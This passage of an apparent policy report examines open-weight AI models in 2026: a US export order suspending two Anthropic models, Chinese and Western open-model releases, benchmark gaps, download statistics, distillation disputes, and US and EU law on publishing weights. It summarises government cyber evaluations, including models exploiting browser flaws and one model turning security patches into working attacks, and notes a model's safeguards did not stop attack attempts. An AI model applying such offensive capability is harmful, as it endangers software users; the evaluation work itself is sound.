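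The block on Hugging Face may have been more useful for controlling where people in China got their models. The Chinese authorities can order ModelScope, a domestic host, to delete a file, whereas Hugging Face is an American company. But they let domestic hosts carry foreign models, so the case does not show what would happen if a government blocked a foreign library and also ordered its own hosts to remove the same files.

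China also let its developers keep publishing abroad. Moonshot put Kimi K2.5 on Hugging Face in 2026, when ordinary users in China could not open the page. A government can evidently restrict the sites its residents visit while its companies supply the rest of the world with models. Because of the block, Hugging Face's download counts miss much of the use inside China.

### The American order on Fable and Mythos

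Anthropic complied at once with the American order of 12 June 2026. Unlike Italy's action against DeepSeek, the order affected far more people than it named.

The suspension covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses, as OpenAI had blocked Italian ones, would not have been enough, because the suspension applied to a French engineer in California but not to an American in Paris. In Bradford's terms, Anthropic could divide its service by location but not by citizenship, so everyone lost access.

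The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), after customers had been without the models for 19 days.

Some customers may have moved to open-weight models as a result, but there is little public evidence of this. Palantir's advice to its customers shows that one company saw the shutdown as a reason to switch, but not how many customers switched. The order named only two models, so customers could also have moved to an older Claude model or a competitor's closed model.

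Summer usage figures alone could not show how much the shutdown affected the use of open models, because these models were already gaining users and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, just after the shutdown ended. If open models' share of requests on some platform rose from 30% in May to 36% in July, after growing by two points a month since the winter, the earlier trend would account for four of the six points. The other two could be due to the shutdown, K3 or anything else that changed. A better test would compare companies that had relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that had used another developer's model.

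Even that test could miss a lasting effect. After losing access to a model overnight, a cautious company might keep an open-weight model ready on its own servers but still send nearly all its requests to Anthropic, so its usage would hardly change until the next shutdown.

### Getting a file once

People have to get around a block every time they use a blocked service, but only once to download an open-weight model. If a workaround succeeds on 80% of days, a person who relies on a blocked chatbot loses, on average, four of every 20 working days. A person downloading weights needs 1.25 attempts on average, and can then use the model offline every day and give copies to colleagues. A block that seriously inconvenienced ChatGPT users might therefore do little to stop people from obtaining a small model.

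Large models are different because few people can run them at home. Someone in Arland who wanted to use a model the size of Kimi K2.5 would probably rely on a hosting company, and Arland could block that company's service, much as Italy and South Korea tried to restrict DeepSeek's. When OpenAI withdrew from Italy, ChatGPT had no other official source. But if one host of Kimi K2.5 withdrew from Arland, its customers could look for another, and Arland would have to deal with each host in turn.

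None of these cases involved a general penalty for using a model. Italy's orders bound OpenAI and DeepSeek, so an Italian programmer who reached ChatGPT through a VPN in April 2023 was not violating the order. OpenAI's restrictions in China came largely from its own terms of service. A rule that fined companies for running certain weights would give them a reason to stop that the programmers and scientists in these studies did not have. Its effect on business use could be much larger than that of any of these blocks, but activity on GitHub and preprint archives would not reveal it. The best evidence would come from corporate audits, cloud contracts and software inventories.

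## Where open models come from and who uses them

Arland's residents can still use models that developers in other countries publish, however well Arland enforces a ban on its own developers. By December 2026, companies in at least three countries had published capable open-weight models.

| Country | Developers, with a recent open-weight model from each |
|---|---|
| China | Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM-5.3), DeepSeek (V4 Pro), Alibaba (Qwen3.5), MiniMax (M2.5) |
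| United States | Amazon (Ergo), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling 2 Small), Meta (Muse Spark Open), NVIDIA (Nemotron 3 Ultra), Google (Gemma 4), OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b) |
| France | Mistral (Large 4) |

The Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and Meituan also publish model weights. Meinhardt and colleagues include open models from Britain and the United Arab Emirates in a chart of capabilities, but the comparison Amazon published in December includes none from either country.

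### Kimi K3 and the releases that followed

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions. It released the model's weights on 27 July.

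Publishing its models helped Moonshot cope with its shortage of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other companies can run an open model on their own chips, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own copy. A developer that is short of chips therefore has a commercial reason to publish, apart from anything its government wants.

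On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 was one of the models Washington had suspended in June.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3 before its weights were released and found it much weaker at hacking than the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, for 20 of the flaws on average, but K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American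 models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Stronger models soon followed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Mistral trained the trillion-parameter Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, 2026). It published the weights in late October after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more of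 the training that follows the initial stage.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) published scores for its own model and its main rivals, which give a rough idea of how far apart the three countries are:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Ergo (US) | Mistral Large 4 (France) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 29.3 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 69.9 |
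| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific tasks) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 76.4 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had a product to promote, but its figures don't look badly skewed. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests Amazon reported, and Moonshot scored Kimi only 2.4 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than Amazon did. Ergo beat Kimi on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, but outsiders cannot check those tasks. In Amazon's comparison, the older GLM-5.3 beat Mistral's Large 4 on all four public coding tests, although Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding.

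### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models in months. They take an open model's score, find an earlier closed model with a similar score, and count the time between the two releases. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on an index that combines many benchmarks when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

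The research group Epoch AI, which compiles that index, estimated in May that the best open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. Its previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months. Score estimates for a single model are rough. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 was 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released the same week.

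CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as capable in cybersecurity as one from February 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the same model is four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates for narrower abilities.

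| Tester and date | Open model | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
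| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models as a group | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the variation comes from task length. AISI gave models 70 short exercises, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model can get stuck on them for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. In similar internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

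The gap between open models and the newest closed ones is harder to estimate. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before those gains when it reported that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, and it cautioned that the result did not predict when an open model would match the newer ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate is at the low end of that range.

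By some measures, open models had nearly caught up with closed ones by autumn. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. But Kimi's score on Terminal-Bench Science was about half that of the best closed model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models also tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't measure. The difference may be small for a company that wants routine programming done but large for a research laboratory.

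An open model can be dangerous even when it is months behind the leading models. Software developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### What downloads, derivatives and requests measure

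Several counts put Chinese open models ahead of American ones, but by very different margins. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent text-generating models. The Decoder published figures for all kinds of models in their first year, and Meinhardt and colleagues give shares of all Hugging Face downloads.

| Downloads counted | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|
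| Prominent text models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Models in their first year, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| All models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |

Both shares are low in the last row because many models have no clear country of origin. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals or from groups with no clear geographic base. Lambert and Brand leave most of these out and assign each remaining model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

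In their data, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, people had downloaded the tracked Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. About 1.05 billion of the Chinese downloads, 550 million of the American and 100 million of the European came in the previous year.

Cumulative download totals lag behind changes in which models are leading. In December 2024, Chinese open models took the lead on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They overtook American models in total downloads only seven months later, because the older American models had already accumulated so many more downloads.

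Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated programs. A software company whose tests fetch a small model 20 times a day adds 600 downloads a month even if nobody uses the model, while a bank that downloads Kimi K3 once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds one. The count also excludes downloads from ModelScope and copies that cloud companies have already stored. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but found similar trends in other data.

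Small models, those with fewer than ten billion parameters, accounted for about three-quarters of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, had 942 million downloads by March 2026, or about 82% of all downloads of Chinese models. In February, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined.

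American developers did much better when Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had fewer than expected. The overall download totals therefore exaggerate China's lead among the larger models that businesses might use for difficult work.

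Newer figures for Qwen are far higher but may not be comparable. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's since the start of the year. Alibaba's total averages 500 million a month, over three times the number Lambert and Brand recorded in February. Some of the difference is probably real growth, and some may come from counting more models.

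Counts of derivatives give a better idea of which models other developers build on. In March 2026 an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress put the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at over 100,000 (Luong, in *Two Loops*, 2026). By August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand use a stricter definition that excludes copies only converted to another format and models with five downloads or fewer. By their count, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. The count relies on uploaders naming the parent model, which many don't do. It also misses products like Cursor's Composer 2, whose makers never publish the weights.

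Most published models are rarely downloaded. By August 2026, 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026).

Requests to hosted models come closer to measuring actual use. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many models and records how much text each one processes. Among the ten most popular open models each month, the Chinese share of this text rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi 27.2%, so use on OpenRouter was much less concentrated in one company than downloads were. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who like to switch between models, and its records leave out companies that run a model on their own servers. The shares also cover only open models, so they don't show how many customers chose closed ones.

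None of these figures shows which country the users are in. A student in Ohio who downloads Qwen adds to the Chinese total, because the count goes by the developer's country. Estimates of use within one country have to rely on other evidence, such as the House committees' findings on American companies. American executives told Axios in July that businesses were turning to open models because the leading closed ones cost too much, and one said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Such comments help explain American demand for Chinese models but do not measure it.

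### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, China is a less independent source of open weights than its number of developers suggests. Many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama. The current dispute is about distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer can distil a closed model without its weights by sending it many questions and saving the answers.

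After Moonshot released K3, American officials accused the company of distilling leading American models and threatened sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence". It said that Chinese models often appeared very soon after American ones and sometimes led the world, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry, while rejecting the charge, argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

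On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies extended the accusation to six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, alleging "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

People who accept that distillation happens disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

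The Commerce Ministry's point about timing is weak. A few months is enough to collect answers from a new model and use them in further training. Moonshot took only about three months to turn K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro, mostly by having the model attempt tasks and rewarding success. But K3.1 Pro then outscored some of the leading American models on Artificial Analysis's index, which suggests that Moonshot did more than copy their answers.

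The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor results at hacking may be a sign of distillation. American companies' services block many requests for working attacks, so anyone collecting their answers would get few good examples. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had put little effort into K3's hacking ability. The official's explanation would have better support if Chinese developers fell steadily further behind after an effective American crackdown on distillation.

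The answer matters mainly for renewal, because closing American services to Chinese developers could make later Chinese releases weaker or slower to appear.

### What would remain if one country stopped publishing

Amazon's scores give a rough measure of how replaceable each country's models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has the best open-weight score on eight of the nine public tests, so removing the American models would not change the best score on those eight. Without the Chinese models, the best score would fall by only 3.7 points on DeepSWE, but by 17.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 14.4 on Terminal-Bench Science. Ergo would then have the best score on all three.

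China's position was stronger before Ergo appeared. Without Ergo, the best Terminal-Bench 4.0 score by an open model from outside China would be Mistral's 30.1, less than half of Kimi's. Ergo's release closed about half of the gap between Mistral and Kimi. Good substitutes for routine programming now come from more than one country, but the hardest tasks still depend much more on Chinese models.

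The leading source of open models has changed quickly before. In Lambert and Brand's data, Europe led in late 2023 because of two Mistral models, the United States led after Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, and China took the lead in 2025. Each region accounted for more than half of downloads while it led. A new source can evidently become dominant within about a year. But users switched because they preferred the newer models, and if a government stopped its developers from publishing, users would have to choose among weaker ones.

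China's many competing developers protect users if any one company fails, but not against a decision by the Chinese government. Several developers could also run short of money at the same time. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to face funding difficulties, as early as late 2026, with visible effects on their models three to nine months later.

Developers can also stop publishing their best work without any government order. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service, even though Alibaba publishes hundreds of other models. OpenAI and Google likewise keep their strongest models closed. Baidu, however, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 after years of arguing for closed models.

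Mistral is probably the most independent alternative to Chinese and American developers because it trained Large 4 from scratch in its own data centres, though it still needed American-designed chips. It could replace Moonshot much more fully than it could replace Alibaba. A company that uses Moonshot's Kimi through a hosting service can try Large 4 by sending its requests elsewhere, but someone who has retrained one of Alibaba's small Qwen models to run on a laptop would have to find another small model and retrain that.

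## What American and European law says about published weights

As of December 2026, neither American federal law nor European Union law forbids developers to publish model weights. Amazon released Ergo and Mistral released Large 4 without needing a licence. American export rules exclude most material that anyone can freely obtain. The EU's AI Act allows publication but imposes duties on developers, the heaviest of which apply to the largest models. Some developers have responded to European rules by telling Europeans not to use weights they can still download.

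### Published files and export controls

The United States controls exports of civilian products with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter may need a licence because a product is on a control list or because of who will use it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export".

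US export regulations normally don't apply to software or technology that has been published. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, it counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. An American can therefore email Ergo's weights to a laboratory in Beijing without an export licence.

The exemption has two exceptions, both of which came out of earlier disputes over copyable files. Published encryption software remains controlled unless its source code meets certain conditions. Files that a machine can turn directly into a gun also remain controlled. BIS added the gun exception in 2020 by amending its own regulations, and it could try to add one for weights above a certain size without an act of Congress.

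The phrase about restrictions could also make the definition harder to apply to some models. A model that anyone can download, but whose licence forbids sharing it with Europeans, fits the definition less neatly than Kimi K2.5, whose permissive licence lets people share the file almost freely.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion rule mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The rule took effect at once, according to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), but companies had until 15 May to comply.

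BIS exempted published weights from its rule. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of this choice, quotes the agency's explanation that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The rule also exempted nearly all models that developers had made by retraining a published one. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a more practical reason for the exemption, that nobody can contain a file's distribution after its release. BIS's reason could cease to apply if open models became more dangerous, but the difficulty of containing released files would remain.

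A company that wanted to store a powerful closed model's weights on a server in a restricted country would have needed a licence, but it could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights. This loophole was probably less important than it looks, because few companies would give away their main product to avoid applying for a licence.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the administration also told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. But the announcement did not repeal the rule, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in May 2026 that Commerce had only begun to rescind it. GAO also found that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.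 The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the government had five years to pursue violations.

BIS repealed the Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign companies' remote use of American chips. The agency adds there that it had never enforced the Diffusion rule. A control on closed weights was therefore still law when Commerce suspended access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but the department had promised not to use it.

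### The government's remaining powers

Commerce relied on a letter instead. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can privately inform one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The June letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a part of the 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

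Whether the order was legal depends partly on what someone receives when they use a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review argues that users receive answers but not the weights, and that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's case plausible but uncertain. The government could argue that some answers contain information needed to develop a controlled product, such as software for cyberattacks. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later, leaving the question open.

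The government has a better argument when a company sends the weights themselves abroad. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. That argument weakens once the developer publishes them. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published software, but this seems unlikely to have worked because Anthropic had not published either model's weights. Moonshot or Amazon could claim the exemption much more easily. The case would be harder to decide if a letter reached an American developer the day before a planned upload, when the weights were still private.

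The 2018 law also requires the government to consider three factors before it controls an emerging technology: the technology's development abroad, the control's effect on development in the United States, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). With so many capable Chinese models available, all three count against a unilateral control on American open weights. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. But American courts usually defer to the government on exports, so they might uphold a control even if these factors count against it.

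The Treasury's sanctions powers are more clearly limited, because the law behind them bars the president from using them to restrict "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model. A separate executive order lets Commerce block foreign information technology that threatens national security. Commerce used that authority in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, so it is a more natural basis than export law for a rule on using models. Some members of Congress want new powers aimed at Chinese models.

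For now, an American developer can usually publish weights without asking any federal agency. Even the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy.

### Bernstein, Junger and the question of speech

If BIS required a licence to publish weights, a developer would probably sue on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Both sides would cite the encryption cases of the 1990s.

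Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when the State Department refused him permission to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. A district court ruled that both the paper and the program's source code, the version programmers write and read, were speech. In 1999 an appeals court agreed about the source code, comparing a cryptographer's use of code to a mathematician's use of equations. It declined to rule on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts these rulings in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

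The appeals court objected to the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline, and were not subject to court review. But it withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the dispute ended before they ruled. The *Bernstein* opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited its reasoning.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding in four states, including Ohio, where law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. A federal appeals court held that source code deserved First Amendment protection as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export controls on encryption, and acknowledged that national security might justify restrictions.

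The appeals court in the DeCSS case also accepted that code could be speech, but it upheld the order against posting the DVD program. Because the order targeted what the program did, it had to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. This standard is easier to meet than strict scrutiny, which courts apply when the government restricts speech because of its message. *The Open Weight Paradox* is therefore too confident in saying that strict scrutiny applies to restrictions on publishing code.

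Rozenshtein thinks weights are much more like object code than source code. A programmer can read a short program and understand the idea in it, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers and tell what the model will do. The fact that people can learn from weights isn't enough to make them speech. Orin Kerr, a law professor, made this point about *Junger*. He observed that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

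Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. The government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is unreadable, since people have a right to play it, and a similar right to use a model might protect its weights. In 2024 Rozenshtein answered that most users did not need the weights, because they used closed models or reached a model through the cloud. That answer is less convincing after June 2026, when every user of Fable and Mythos lost access overnight. It is also weak for a company that wants to retrain a model in its own way.

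People who favour First Amendment protection for weights argue that publishing them is part of scientific communication. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, urged NTIA to consider the First Amendment when weighing limits on open models (CDT 2024). Researchers study weights to learn how models work, although they need software to do it. Rozenshtein compares this to reading the raw output of a seismograph, but argues that people mainly use weights to run a model.

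In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) relies on two other rights. One is the right to receive information, whatever its source. The other is editorial control, which Bartholdi thinks developers exercise when they choose training data and guardrails. A court could accept both arguments and still uphold a ban on publishing weights, because the developer could offer the same model as a service. The right to receive information would be a stronger argument against a ban on using Chinese models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the Post Office to deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad.

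The government's best recent precedent for such a ban is probably the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating in the United States, mainly because China might get Americans' data. That reason would not apply to a copy of Kimi on an American company's server, so the government would need another reason, such as evidence of hidden flaws in the model.

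Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government little room to regulate open models. Courts would probably be more likely to uphold a rule based on a model's measured ability, such as writing working cyberattacks, than one based on its political opinions.

### A licence designed to survive in court

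In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, because nobody knows whether courts will treat weights as speech.

Courts have worked out such protections for other kinds of licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The justices required the board to decide quickly and to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and the court then had to rule promptly. The *Bernstein* judges applied these requirements to the encryption rules and found that the rules did not meet them.

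An equivalent system for weights might give officials 30 days to test a model and require them to justify a refusal before a judge. The Commerce Department's June letter included neither provision. Anthropic received it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and removed the models within hours.

Testing a powerful model quickly is difficult but possible. British and American government testers produced a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities in the 11 days between its launch and the release of its weights. A full assessment would take longer, and a developer could reasonably complain if officials kept extending the deadline. Protecting developers against repeated extensions would make a release rule more likely to survive in court.

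### California and New York

Two American states regulate the largest models, including those with published weights, but neither forbids publishing them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so publishing the weights triggers the duty to release a report.

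New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law after amendments. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters, but fining Amazon will be easier than fining a Chinese company with no American office.

### When an upload reaches the European market

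The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model when its developer places it on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's preamble mentions direct downloads, so a foreign developer like the Borland company probably places its model on the EU market when it uploads the weights to a site that Europeans can use. A hobbyist who uploads a model with no commercial purpose may not be placing it on the market.

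Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties depend on the licence and on whether the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of serious harm across the EU from a highly capable model.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
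| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source under the Act. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely, and the developer must publish its weights and information about its design. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) argues that the Act does not define open-source AI precisely, which encourages developers to release "openish" models and claim the benefits. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines partly addressed this by ruling out licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask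 Meta for permission. Lawfare found that Llama 3.2 also fell short of the open-source movement's own definition, partly because Meta had not released the training data.

The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A common way to estimate this is to multiply six operations by the number of weights the model uses at a time, and then by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

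6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the European threshold, yet DeepSeek V3 beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek published. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

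The EU has postponed much of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. Kazeeva notes that a 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, moved deadlines from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

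Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an order to withdraw a published model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The Act's duties for importers and distributors concern finished AI systems, so it is unclear how far they apply to a platform that only stores weights.

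In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that the EU has almost no power over a foreign developer that gives its model away. The article's main precedent is Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Five European regulators fined it a total of about €100 million for privacy violations, and it refused to pay. Cerqueira Da Costa says DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are in the same position.

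This is too sweeping, at least for Alibaba, which runs data centres in Germany and sells to European shoppers through AliExpress. Three per cent of its annual revenue would be roughly $4 billion. DeepSeek has less to lose, as its response to the Italian privacy order showed.

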